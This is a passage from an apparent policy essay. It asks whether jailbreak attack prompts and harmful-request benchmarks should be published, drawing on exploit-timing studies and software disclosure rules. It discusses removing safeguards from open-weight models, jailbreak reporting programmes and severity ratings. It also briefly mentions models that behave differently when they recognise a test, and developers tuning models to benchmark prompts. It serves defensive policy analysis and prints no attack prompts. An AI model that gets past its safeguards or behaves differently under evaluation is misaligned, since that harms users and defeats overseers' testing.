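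A more direct experiment would have one team strip a model using public lists while an equally skilled team used only requests it had written itself. The organisers would record the hours each team spent, then test both models on a third set that neither team had seen. They could do this inside a laboratory without releasing a stripped model. If the second team finished a day later with a model that was just as compliant, withholding a list would cause a delay of about a day, and only for the first person who needed a new list, since that person could share it.

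## What exploit timing studies found after attack code was published

Security researchers have been timing attacks on software for about twenty years, and some have compared flaws that had public attack code with flaws that had none. Nobody has timed safeguard removal with and without a public test, so these results are the closest available measurement of how much publication helps attackers, although attack code helps an attacker far more than a list of harmful requests does.

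### The life of a software flaw

A flaw begins when a programmer's mistake goes out in a released product. A researcher who later finds it will usually tell the product's maker, while an attacker won't. The maker writes a fix, and the flaw gets an entry in a public catalogue called the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list. At some point someone may publish exploit code, a program or worked demonstration that uses the flaw to break in. Organisations install the fix over the following weeks or months, while attackers look for machines that still lack it.

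These events often happen in a different order. *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 6*, a 2020 report from the data research firm Cyentia Institute, traced 473 flaws that entered the catalogue in 2019 and that attackers later used. Only 16% followed the most common sequence, and the rest followed more than 100 others. About 24% of the exploit code came out before the fix, and about 11% of the flaws had a recorded attack before the fix.

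Researchers can date the catalogue entry and the fix quite accurately. They can also date exploit code if someone posted it where they look, but they miss code that criminals sell or keep to themselves. Attacks are the hardest to date. Firewalls, antivirus programs and decoy computers mostly recognise an attack by its signature, a pattern that someone wrote after learning about the flaw, so attacks may have begun before the first one recorded. These tools also record attempts whether or not they succeed, sometimes on machines that don't run the vulnerable software.

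Researchers also measure from different starting points. Time to exploit usually means the number of days from the release of a fix to the first known attack using the flaw, so it is negative if the attack came first. VulnCheck, a security company, counts from the day a flaw is published in the US national vulnerability database to the day the company adds it to its own list of exploited flaws. Two trackers can therefore report quite different numbers for the same attacks.

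### Exploit code that came out before the fix

Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7* (2021) is the largest study to compare early and late exploit code. It covers 59,695 flaws that entered the catalogue between 2017 and 2020. Kenna Security, which sold software for deciding which flaws to fix first, commissioned the study and supplied scan and repair records from nearly 500 organisations. The attack records came from Kenna's own sources and from Fortinet, a firewall maker.

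Of all the flaws, 6.5% had public exploit code, 3.7% had recorded attacks, and 1.3% had both. About one in five flaws with public code had recorded attacks, compared with about one in 39 without it. However, the researchers could find no public code for about two thirds of the attacked flaws.

The Cyentia Institute then compared flaws whose attack code came out before the fix with flaws whose attack code came out afterwards. Attack activity came an average of 98 days earlier in the first group (median 90 days). The institute considered three explanations.

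Publishing attack code before a fix did not prompt organisations to make repairs sooner, which was one way it was supposed to help defenders. In the first year after a flaw entered the catalogue, the mean repair time was 63 days when the code came first and 53 days when the fix came first. These means are approximations because many machines were still unrepaired at the end, but the time taken to repair half of the machines was also longer when the code came first (112 days against 97). The ten-day difference isn't good evidence that early code slows repair, since nobody can install a fix that doesn't exist yet.

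The second explanation was that early code lets defenders write signatures sooner and so notice attacks already under way. If so, recorded attacks should jump on the day a signature comes into use. The first recorded attack did fall on that day for 17% of the attacked flaws. But less than 0.2% of all recorded attack activity happened then, and most activity built up slowly over the following months. Signatures also tended to appear sooner when the fix came before the code, the opposite of what this explanation implies.

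The third explanation, that early code helps attackers, was the only one the Cyentia Institute could not reject. It reported that attacked flaws with public code had nearly 15 times as much attack activity as those without it, across six times as many organisations. Some kinds of flaw are easy to use without code, which could blur the comparison. When the institute looked only at flaws that let an attacker run programs on someone else's machine, the ratio of attack activity rose to nearly 30.

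The 98-day figure comes from comparing early code with late code, while the ratio of 15 comes from comparing flaws that had public code with flaws that had none.

The previous volume estimated the same shift at 47 days. The figure doubled mainly because the new study followed flaws for up to two years instead of about 15 months, and the gap between the two curves of attack activity widens over time. A study with a longer record would probably find an even larger shift. The direction of the result therefore deserves more weight than the number, and the Cyentia Institute told readers not to get too caught up in the difference between 47 and 98.

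### What other researchers counted

Public exploit code is rare, but it usually appears quickly. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) found public exploits for 3,164 of the 75,807 flaws it studied over six years. The median time to publication was two days, but a minority of very late exploits raised the mean to 91. Organisations in the 2020 Cyentia data took about a month to repair half of their vulnerable machines after a fix became available. Much of the public code must therefore have appeared while most of the vulnerable machines were still exposed.

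Bilge and Dumitras (2013), in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, studied what happens when the flaw itself becomes public, with or without attack code. In records from 11 million computers running Symantec's security products, they found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, 11 of which were not previously known to have been used that early. The attacks before disclosure lasted 312 days on average, and for 15 of the 18 flaws they reached fewer than 1,000 of the computers. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000. For the flaw with the smallest increase, Symantec recorded 183 more malicious files a day than before.

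An older study, *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006), used a better comparison on much less data. It recorded attacks on 14 decoy computers during nine periods of about a week each in 2002 and 2003. It followed 328 flaws and compared the change in attacks after a flaw became public with the change over the same period for flaws that were still secret. Publication added about 0.74 attacks a day.

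Releasing a fix for a flaw that was already public cut attacks by about 0.48 a day. Releasing one for a secret flaw seemed to increase attacks, though the increase was within the margin of error. Arora and colleagues thought that fixes give attackers new information. On average, the first attack came 16 days after publication when a fix accompanied the announcement and 40 days after when none did.

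These estimates are fragile because only 44 of the 328 flaws attracted any attacks. In another of the study's statistical models, a fix for a public flaw was associated with slightly more attacks rather than fewer.

Arora and colleagues also cite earlier work, co-written by two of them, which found that early disclosure leads makers to release fixes sooner. The Cyentia study didn't test this, because it measured how quickly organisations install fixes rather than how quickly makers write them. Early publication may therefore help by putting public pressure on makers, a benefit that the 63-day and 53-day figures don't capture.

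In *The CVE Wayback Machine*, the most useful of the later studies, Pauley, Barford and McDaniel (2023) recorded traffic sent to 5 million addresses in Amazon's cloud over two years and identified about 146,000 attacks on 63 newly published flaws. Public exploit code came before the first observed attack for only 39% of the flaws, but it came before 95% of the individual attacks.

Both percentages can be true because a few attackers start early, but most attacks come later, when anyone can copy the method. The early attackers have the skill to write an exploit or the money to buy one, and they often act quietly. If this pattern is general, publishing exploit code has little effect on whether a flaw is ever used, but a much larger effect on how many people use it.

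### Whether the code causes the attacks

Volume 7 claims to have ruled out every other explanation for the 98-day shift, but it tested only faster repair and earlier detection, and at least three others remain.

Exploit code and attacks may go together because researchers and criminals are drawn to the same flaws, such as those that are easy to use or affect a popular product. This could happen even if no criminal ever read the code. The Cyentia Institute offered a similar explanation in its 2020 volume, where exploit code tended to appear in a burst around the release of the fix. It thought the burst was more likely a sign that everyone had realised at once that the flaw was important than that one event had caused the other. It also warned that it had not yet accounted for confounding factors, such as the type of flaw.

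Some obvious factors that might attract both attackers and people who publish exploit code turn out to matter little. Householder and colleagues found that a higher severity score made public code only slightly more likely, and attackers in the Cyentia data paid little attention to severity scores. The 2020 volume also found only a very weak link between how widely people use a product and how often attackers target it. But Householder's team found that some categories of flaw were much more likely than others to get public code, and neither study measured how easy each flaw was to exploit, which probably matters most. Cyentia came closest to comparing similar flaws when it looked only at remote attacks. The ratio went up in that comparison, which counts against the simplest version of this objection.

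A second problem affects only the 98-day figure. The Cyentia Institute counted attacks from the release of the fix, so a slow fix can produce the same shift even if the exploit code has no effect. Suppose two flaws become public on 1 January and attacks on both start on 1 March, whether or not anyone publishes exploit code. One maker releases its fix on 1 January and the other on 1 April. Attacks then start 59 days after the fix in the first case and 31 days before it in the second, a shift of 90 days. The slower fix also leaves three months in which someone could post exploit code before it, so that flaw is more likely to end up in the group with early code. Slow fixes probably account for some of the 98 days, but the published figures aren't enough to tell how much.

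The third problem is that a few flaws attract most of the attacks, so an average can mislead. *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk* (2018) describes an analysis of about 20 flaws that attackers used before disclosure, in which two accounted for millions of attacks and most of the others for a few dozen each. For example, ten flaws without public code might attract 10 attacks each, while of ten flaws with public code, nine might also attract 10 each and one might attract 1,410. The second group would average 150 attacks per flaw, 15 times as many as the first, even though publication made no difference to nine of its ten flaws. The finding that public code went with attacks on six times as many organisations is somewhat reassuring, because the whole distribution shifted, not only its extreme end.

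The evidence is strongest against the objection about detection. Besides the signature test, Pauley and colleagues provide independent evidence. They kept their recordings and searched them again with signatures that experts wrote later, so they could find attacks that nobody would have recognised at the time. The attacks still clustered after publication. Bilge and Dumitras could look back in a similar way because Symantec had kept a history of the programs people downloaded, including ones not yet known to be malicious. Their method would have missed files that criminals stopped using before Symantec learned to recognise them, but such files seem unlikely to account for an increase of several orders of magnitude.

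Kenna, the study's sponsor, stood to benefit from a finding that public exploit code matters, because its product used such code as one sign that a flaw was dangerous. Kenna also supplied most of the data. This doesn't make the result wrong, and a separate firm did the analysis and reported its tests in some detail. But Kenna's involvement makes the cloud traffic study's similar finding more valuable, because academics ran that study with public research money.

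However, Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, found no consistent correlation between when an exploit was released and when it was used in attacks, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. Mandiant examined 138 flaws from 2023 that attackers had used. Arora and colleagues also included the availability of exploit code in their main model and found no significant effect. This is weak evidence, because the margin of error was wide enough to hide a large effect in either direction.

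Mandiant's finding is harder to dismiss, but it concerns when attacks happen, not how many there are, so it conflicts more with the 98-day shift than with the ratio of 15. The cloud traffic data also suggest that public code is weakly linked to the first attack and strongly linked to the total number of attacks. Publishing code for a random half of a set of similar flaws could settle the matter, but nobody is likely to run that experiment because it would put real users at risk.

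Public exploit code probably increases the number of attacks, perhaps by a lot, but 15 times is better read as an upper estimate of the average effect. The evidence that it makes the first attack happen sooner is much weaker.

### Attacks that come before the fix

Mandiant's mean time to exploit fell from 63 days in 2018 to an estimated −7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant*, which dates the first figure to 2018–19, supplies the steps in between:

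| Period | Mean time to exploit |
|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 days |
| 2021–22 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 (estimate) | −7 days |

In *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant's annual report on the break-ins it investigates, Kutscher (2026) interprets the latest figure to mean that attackers routinely exploit vulnerabilities before a fix exists.

That reading is reasonable, but the mean alone can't establish it. If attackers use six flaws 25 days before the fix and four flaws 20 days after it, the mean is −7 days, and in most cases they didn't wait for the fix. If they instead use one flaw 160 days before the fix and nine flaws 10 days after it, the mean is still −7 days, but in nine cases out of ten they waited.

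The share of flaws that attackers used before a fix was available is more informative. In Mandiant's 2023 data, 97 of 138 flaws (70%) were zero-days of this kind. The mean that year was still positive, so the two measures can conflict. Together, though, a high share of zero-days and a falling mean are good evidence that many attackers find or buy their own exploits instead of waiting for someone to publish them.

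Some attackers who struck before the fix may still have had help from published code. If someone posts exploit code while the maker is still working on the fix, an attacker who copies it the next day also has a negative time to exploit. But code published after the fix can't have caused an attack that came before the fix. So the more often attackers strike before the fix, the less a policy of holding back code until after it can do to prevent the first attack. The policy may still do a lot to limit the thousands of attacks that follow.

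The trend is somewhat uncertain. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* notes that the dates of first attacks are often undisclosed or known only to the month or quarter, and that some of the 2023 dates are estimates. Undisclosed early attacks would make the true mean even lower. However, Mandiant grouped its 2023 flaws by year of disclosure. If it did the same for 2025, the latest mean would be too low, because there has been less time for late first attacks on those flaws to occur.

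Other figures from 2026 also show attackers moving quickly, though each measures something different. Rapid7 (2026), another security company, found that the median time between a flaw's publication and its appearance on the US government's list of known exploited flaws fell from 8.5 days to 5 in 2025, and the mean from 61 days to 28.5. The first attack may come much earlier than the listing. Pauley and colleagues compared their own recordings with the same list and often saw attacks more than 30 days before a flaw was listed. The shorter median could therefore mean faster attackers, faster officials or both.

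GreyNoise's *The Internet Changes Before the Advisory Drops* reports that over 103 days, the company's sensors across the internet detected 104 surges of traffic aimed at particular makers of network equipment. In 68 cases, a flaw in the same maker's products was disclosed afterward, a median of 11 days later. That suggests some attackers knew about the flaws in advance, but a surge doesn't prove that anyone was using the particular flaw later disclosed, and the other 36 surges had no matching disclosure.

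All three companies sell defences against fast attackers, so the size of these numbers deserves some scepticism, but governments have reported the same general pattern. Schneier on Security's *Most of 2023’s Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days* (2024) quotes a joint finding by agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, that a majority of the flaws attackers used most often in 2023 began as zero-days. The agencies also found that attackers have the most success with a flaw in the two years after its disclosure, and that it becomes less useful as more systems get the fix.

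### Attack prompts and models that never get the fix

This evidence applies mainly to a benchmark's attack prompts, which are the part most like exploit code. The ratio of 15 is not an estimate of the effect of publishing a list of plain harmful requests. The closest software counterpart to such a list is a set of test cases, and none of these studies measured the effect of publishing those.

Attack prompts will likely follow the pattern in the cloud traffic data. Skilled people will find ways past a model's refusals without a public collection, and some will do so before the developer knows there is a problem. A public collection would mostly help the larger number of people who can't find these ways themselves. This supports the decision by Maple and colleagues to withhold the prompts in the MLCommons benchmark.

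Safeguard removal differs from software exploitation because most people copy the stripped model itself, which they can download and use without testing anything. If a public list of requests helps anyone, it helps the few people who strip models, and they resemble the early software attackers who depend least on what others publish. The software evidence therefore gives little support to the claim that withholding plain requests would slow safeguard removal, even if it gives a fair amount of support to withholding attack prompts.

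The other major difference is the fix. In software, publishing exploit code does less damage the longer the publisher waits, because organisations keep installing the fix. The 2020 Cyentia data put the time to repair half of the vulnerable machines at about a month and the time to repair 80% at about five months. Here is how that compares with copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded and choose to keep:

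| Wait between the fix and publication | Software machines still exposed | Downloaded model copies still exposed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 1 month | about 50% | 100% |
| 5 months | about 20% | 100% |

Repair speeds also vary greatly between products. In the 2021 study, organisations took about 22 days to repair half of the flaws in Google and Microsoft products and about 900 days for Linux and SAP software. The Cyentia Institute partly credited automatic updates for the faster repairs. Updates to a closed model are an extreme case of automatic updating. Downloaded models are repaired more slowly than even the slowest software, because many people who keep an old copy want the weakness that a new version would remove.

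Waiting to publish an attack prompt until the developer has responded protects users of a closed model quite well, but it does not protect downloaded copies of a model.

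## Disclosure rules in software security and their use for AI jailbreaks

Security researchers argued for decades about how long to wait before publishing a flaw and who should decide. Many now accept a compromise called coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the product's maker first and publishes once the flaw is fixed or a deadline passes. Several groups want similar rules for jailbreaks, and a benchmark team with working attack prompts could try to follow them.

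### Why deadlines arose

The two older, simpler options are full disclosure and secrecy. Under full disclosure, the finder publishes everything at once. This warns users and pushes the maker to fix the flaw quickly, but attackers get the same information at the same time, often before a fix exists. Under secrecy, the finder tells nobody, or tells only the maker, who decides whether to inform the public. This works as long as nobody else finds the flaw, but it lets the maker delay the repair.

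Coordinated disclosure without a deadline had much the same weakness. Google's researchers practised it for more than a decade before the company set up Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software. According to Google Project Zero (2019), many fixes took more than six months and some never came.

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated repairs of software flaws since 1988, was early to set a disclosure deadline. Menke (2000), in *CERT will publicize all new security vulnerabilities within 45 days*, reported that CERT/CC would publish new flaws within 45 days whether or not a fix existed. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* explains that without responsible publication, people who find flaws often feel they have to go public themselves to force a repair. So the deadline is meant to keep finders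 from publishing too soon as well as to hurry slow software makers.

### The current rules

CERT/CC still publishes flaws 45 days after the first report by default. It usually publishes earlier if a flaw is under active attack, and it publishes later if the flaw requires a change to a technical standard. Before publication, it tells people it trusts about the flaw if they can contribute to a solution, including the makers of the affected products, outside experts and operators of critical infrastructure that it thinks are at risk.

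Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gives the maker 90 days to release a fix and then gives users 30 days to install it:

| What the maker does | When Project Zero publishes the details |
|---|---|
| Releases a fix on day 47 | Day 77 |
| Releases a fix on day 83 | Day 113 |
| Gets a grace period and releases a fix by day 104 | Day 120 |
| Releases no fix | Day 90 |

A maker that misses the deadline without a grace period also loses the 30 days for users to install the fix. If attackers are already using the flaw, the maker has seven days to fix it instead of 90.

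By July 2025, vendors had fixed 95.5% of the flaws that Project Zero reported under its deadline. One vendor responded 40% faster over a seven-year period, and another doubled the regularity of its security updates. These are Project Zero's own figures, and the team concedes that some vendors prioritized its reports over those without a deadline. Part of the gain may therefore have come from handling other people's reports more slowly.

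In July 2025, Project Zero began a trial of early notices. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it now names the maker and product and gives the report date and deadline, but no technical details. In the team's announcement, Willis (2025) explained that fixes often stall between the company that writes them and the companies that must build them into phones and other products. With early notice, those companies know to expect a fix.

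The trial was still running in November 2026. On 3 November, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page listed 44 unfixed flaws whose deadlines had not passed and six that were overdue, five of them in Google's own Android and Pixel products. For most of the fixed flaws, the page does not give the date the fix first reached a user's device, so it is hard to tell whether the trial has shortened the delay.

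In July 2026, government agencies from the US, the UK, Japan and the Netherlands jointly advised software makers to publish a policy on how researchers should report flaws. The advice appears in *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a guide from the American cybersecurity agency CISA. According to SecureWorld's *Cybersecurity Agencies Standardize Guidance for Vulnerability Disclosure*, the guide also sets a target of two to three business days for assessing a report and advises against blanket non-disclosure agreements.

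### The economic case for a deadline

A software maker pays for a repair but bears only part of the harm from delay. In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) modelled a public body that sets a protected period before disclosure and a maker that then chooses when to release a fix. They found that makers left to themselves typically release fixes later than would be best for society, and that a shorter protected period can make them release fixes sooner.

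Suppose, with invented numbers, that each week of delay in a fix costs society $1 million, including $100,000 for the software's maker. Finishing a week sooner would cost the maker $300,000. Society would gain $700,000 overall, but the maker would lose $200,000, so it waits. Now suppose that publication would lead to more attacks and angrier customers, raising the maker's own loss to $500,000 for each week the fix is late. Finishing a week sooner would then save the maker $200,000.

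The deadline can also harm users, who face more attacks with no fix if the maker misses it. The public body therefore has to weigh faster repairs against that danger. But Arora, Telang and Xu found that giving the maker a longer protected period doesn't always produce a better fix.

### Rescorla's doubt

All this assumes that finding and disclosing flaws is worthwhile, which Rescorla doubted in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* If a researcher discloses a flaw and the maker releases a fix at the same time, attackers learn about the flaw and exploit machines whose owners are slow to install the fix. If the researcher keeps quiet, there may be no attacks. But a criminal may also find the flaw, exploit it privately, and eventually reveal it, leading to public attacks as well.

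Disclosure therefore reduces the expected cost of attacks only if:

chance of rediscovery × (cost of private attacks + cost of public attacks) > cost of public attacks

Suppose the private attacks would cost $25 million and the public ones $100 million. Disclosure then lowers the expected cost only if the chance that a criminal finds the flaw is above 80%.

Rescorla looked for evidence that researchers were using up the supply of software flaws. If they were, each program would get safer and its remaining flaws would become harder to find. The data, mostly from 1997 to 2002, gave only weak support for this. On the most generous reading, half of the flaws in a program would be found in about 2.5 years, but the data were also consistent with no depletion. If the supply is practically endless, a criminal is very unlikely to find the same flaw as the researcher, and removing one flaw leaves attackers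 with plenty of others.

Rescorla argued that even if someone would eventually find every flaw, most people would prefer an attack later to an attack now. If future costs are discounted at 3% a year, disclosure would be worthwhile only if discovery by a criminal were at least 12% more costly than discovery by a researcher.

The best reply to Rescorla is that he left out the pressure on software makers. He mentions the idea that embarrassment leads to better software but sets it aside for lack of good data. Arora, Telang and Xu put a related pressure at the centre of their model. Some evidence also suggests that flaws do run out. Ozment (2005) found that the rate of new flaw reports in old code from the OpenBSD operating system was declining, although later work with more data found a slower decline that started later.

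Rescorla also acknowledged that the calculation changes if a maker can fix a flaw without disclosing it. Software makers struggle to do this because attackers can study the fix to find the flaw. A developer of a closed AI model can change the model or its filters on its own servers, where outsiders cannot examine the fix. Repairing a jailbreak this way does the public very little harm, so reporting it privately to the developer is worthwhile even if nobody else is likely to find it. Publishing the jailbreak afterwards needs a separate justification, such as putting pressure on the developer or helping other companies learn from it.

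### How soon others find the same flaw

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied a private collection of about 200 exploits for the research organisation RAND to find out how often outsiders discovered and disclosed the flaws that these exploits used. CyberScoop reported that the figure was 0.87% after 90 days, about 5.7% after a year and 40% after 14 years.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) measured how often two parties reported the same flaw to a software maker. Its 2,679 records, mostly of serious flaws, came from Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL, a library that encrypts web traffic. The overall rediscovery rate was 12.7%, ranging from 3.5% for OpenSSL to 21.9% for Android. The paper also cites Ozment's earlier figure of just under 8% for Microsoft flaws.

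In Rescorla's formula, each rate implies how bad private attacks would have to be for disclosure to pay:

| Estimate | Rediscovery rate | Private attacks must cost at least |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, after 90 days | 0.87% | 114 times as much as public ones |
| RAND, after one year | 5.7% | 17 times |
| Herr and colleagues, all products | 12.7% | 7 times |
| Herr and colleagues, Android | 21.9% | 3.6 times |
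| RAND, after 14 years | 40% | 1.5 times |

The last column varies widely, so anyone who quotes a single rediscovery rate should state the time period it covers. Herr and Ablon (2017) made this point in *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, when they presented their findings together. RAND's low figures appealed to people who think governments should keep some flaws for spying. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* observed that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough, officials acting in good faith would rarely vote to disclose them.

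But even the highest rate doesn't satisfy the formula unless private attacks do more damage than public ones. That seems unusual, because Bilge and Dumitras found that attacks increased sharply after disclosure, although private attackers may choose more valuable targets. On Rescorla's assumptions, then, disclosing a typical flaw isn't worthwhile. The main arguments for deadlines are that they speed up repairs and that defenders learn from published flaws.

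The two studies' results differ partly because they counted different things. RAND's exploits came from a private group that may have preferred flaws others were unlikely to find. BASIC, a security think tank, thought the 5.7% figure was too low because it left out other parties working on the same products. Herr and colleagues studied popular products that many people search for flaws, often for payment. Their count may also be too low, because people have little reason to report a flaw once the maker has fixed it. In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries happened within about a month of the first report, which suggests that a flaw known to one researcher can soon be found by another.

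Both studies also predate AI systems that search for flaws. One built by the security firm Mandiant found more than 100 critical flaws in two days, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy. People who run similar tools on the same code will probably find the same flaws more often. The security specialist Himanshu Anand cites cases of different researchers reporting the same critical flaw at once, according to ThreatCluster's summary of his argument, *90-Day Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Declared Obsolete Due to AI Advancements*. Anand also says that AI tools can turn a fix into a working exploit in as little as 30 minutes.

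More frequent rediscovery of flaws is a reason to report them quickly and shorten deadlines. Faster exploitation makes it more dangerous to publish a flaw before most users have installed the fix. Software maintainers may also be unable to meet shorter deadlines. A July issue of *Policy Pulse* described them as overwhelmed by the volume of reports from AI tools.

### When word leaks before the fix

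An embargo can also fail. Suppose researchers privately report a critical flaw in software that runs millions of websites, and word gets out two days before the maintainers can release a fix. Attackers then know where to look before site owners can install a fix.

The site owners can still limit access to their sites until the fix arrives. That would prevent some attacks, but users would lose the service, so the leak would do some harm even if nobody exploited the flaw.

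A developer could likewise suspend a closed model while dealing with a leaked jailbreak, but it cannot suspend an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

### Attempts to write rules for AI

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI systems, on which the finder estimates how severe and widespread the flaw is. It also calls on developers to accept reports on a wide range of flaws and to promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow agreed rules. Reports would go to the developer and, through a shared coordination centre, to other companies whose systems might have the same flaw. The proposal deals mainly with getting reports to the right people, and less with how long a finder should wait before publishing.

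Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) found in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. For jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, both companies required researchers to apply to a programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's terms covered even jailbreaks it had already fixed. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting flaws. When Barton-Cooper emailed evidence of a serious jailbreak to SpaceXAI in October 2025, the only response was automated.

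Barton-Cooper and Gleave both look for jailbreaks and would benefit from better terms, but the companies' published rules support most of their complaint. A permanent confidentiality agreement removes the disclosure deadline that pressures a company to fix the flaw. It may also prevent a researcher from warning a second company whose model has the same weakness. Developers may also have a legal reason to stay silent, since a record of known risks could help someone prove negligence.

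One proposal would create an independent clearinghouse, modelled on CERT/CC, to receive reports, notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies, and publish statistics after a limited embargo. FLARE-AI, a tool that university researchers released in July 2026, already sends reports about AI systems to CERT/CC, but developers can choose whether to respond.

Anthropic's rules for cybersecurity jailbreaks are more open. Its programme covers Claude Fable 5, which the company withdrew within days of its 2026 launch and later re-released. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the withdrawal to US government pressure over an alleged cybersecurity jailbreak, and suspect the same pressure explains the better terms.

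| | Clearinghouse proposal | Anthropic's cybersecurity programme |
|---|---|---|
| Who learns first | All affected developers and relevant government bodies, at the same time | Anthropic, though the finder may also tell other affected companies |
| When the finder can publish | After a limited embargo that allows time for a fix | On a date coordinated with Anthropic |
| What the public learns | A general account of the method, plus statistics on frequency, severity and repair times | The finding, once the date arrives |
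| Who rates severity | The clearinghouse, with outside specialists and a shared rubric | Anthropic, with its draft scale |

Anthropic has been developing the draft scale with industry partners. It runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take an attacker beyond tools that are already available?
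- How many different harmful tasks does it work on?
- How little effort does it take to turn it into a real attack?
- How easily could an attacker obtain it?

If the jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, the reviewers stop and rate it 0. Otherwise the four scores add up to a provisional level. Reviewers can raise this level, for example if the developer will not have a fix soon, but they cannot lower it.

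Anthropic illustrates the first question with Log4Shell, a software flaw disclosed in December 2021. A jailbroken model that could find the flaw that month, before any other tool could, would receive a serious rating, but one that found it today would score 0 because every scanner detects it. The same comparison with the best substitute matters for benchmarks, and by that standard there would be little reason to keep a list of plain harmful requests secret.

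Publishing an attack prompt could also raise the jailbreak's severity rating on this scale, even if the model hasn't changed. Part of the rating is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique, which scores 0 if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential and the maximum if it is public.

### Where the software rules fit badly

One attack prompt may work on models from several companies. CERT/CC has long handled similar cases in software. *Cybersecurity Information Sharing* (Sridhar, Householder and colleagues, 2021) analysed 434,000 CERT/CC emails about 46,000 software flaws. The average case involved about eight email addresses, but the largest involved 1,222. The paper also cites a study in which software makers released fixes 1.64 times faster when a flaw affected several of them, possibly because none wanted to be last.

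Every extra recipient of a report can leak it. Project Zero refuses by default to share its reports with third parties, partly because it has seen early sharing lead to leaks and slower fixes. CERT/CC and the proposed clearinghouse accept that risk to reach everyone who needs to make a fix. For jailbreaks, their argument seems stronger, at least when reports are shared among a handful of large developers. Telling everyone who hosts a modified copy of an open-weight model would be close to publishing the report.

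It is also hard to tell when a developer has fixed a jailbreak. A researcher can often check a software fix by running the original demonstration again, but if an attack prompt stops working, the developer may have blocked only that wording. Google has said that such problems require "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" and that disclosure programmes aren't the right solution. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole family of jailbreaks from a few examples.

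This disagreement matters because jailbreaks seem plentiful. Research by one of the two writers found tens to hundreds of jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of harmful request in two of four leading models. If a repair stops only the reported prompt, Rescorla's worry about an endless supply applies fully, and a deadline achieves little. There is good reason to report a jailbreak when the repair stops the whole family it belongs to, because other people would probably have found that family soon.

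A deadline for fixing jailbreaks would therefore need a test of whether the fix worked, such as a low rate of harmful answers to new prompts from the same family. The test should also include harmless requests, because a developer could stop the attack by making the model refuse more requests of every kind. Anthropic says it made Fable 5's filters block some harmless cybersecurity requests as a safety margin, and a developer facing a 90-day deadline might widen such a margin instead of making a more precise fix.

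The disclosure rules fit a benchmark less well than a single jailbreak, because a benchmark measures a general weakness. For instance, the average that Maple and colleagues reported for disguised requests doesn't identify a single fault that anyone could fix by a deadline. They could publish such averages without an embargo, since the numbers alone would be of little help to an attacker. Sending the attack prompts to developers first would make more sense, but a developer could train its model on those exact prompts and improve the score without making the model much safer.

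Software disclosure rules fit open-weight models least well, because a waiting period does not protect the copies that people already have. Telling the developer that people can strip the model's safeguards also does little, because developers already know.

Developers can still fix a jailbreak in the next release, and companies that host the model can switch to that version or add their own filters. This is a good reason to report jailbreaks privately, which takes almost no effort. It doesn't justify publishing the prompts after a fixed period, because people who want a model without safeguards have no reason to adopt the new release. As newer models become more capable, old copies become less attractive to people who want the best available help, but an old model may still be good enough for many harmful purposes.

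Reporting weaknesses in open-weight models is therefore most useful before release, while the developer can still change every copy. Government institutes tested Kimi K3 before its release, and a benchmark team could do the same with attack prompts or tamper-resistance tests. The release date would be the deadline. This would work only if the developer let outsiders test the model early enough and was willing to postpone the release over a serious finding.

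## What happens to a test once its questions are public

A model's test score is useful only if it predicts how the model will respond to new requests. Publishing the test can make the score less predictive in three ways.

Public test questions can end up in the web text that developers use to train models. This is called contamination, and it can happen unintentionally. A developer can also tune to the test on purpose, by training on the public questions or by keeping whichever version of a model scores best on them. Separately, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, even if it has never seen the questions.

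Unpublished questions solve the first two problems. They help much less with recognition, because a new question can still look like a test question. But the first two problems give benchmark teams a reason to withhold some requests, even if that never slows down anyone who removes a model's safeguards.

Deliberately tuning a model on a public benchmark isn't always cheating. Training it to refuse the benchmark's requests is close to ordinary safety training and may well make it safer, whereas a developer who trains a model on the answers to a maths test learns nothing from its score. Tuning on a refusal benchmark becomes a problem when the model improves on the listed requests and hardly anywhere else.

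### The evidence from capability tests

Researchers have studied contamination mostly in capability tests, which measure what a model can do, such as solve maths problems or find facts. Each question in these tests has a right answer, and it is fairly easy to write another of the same difficulty.

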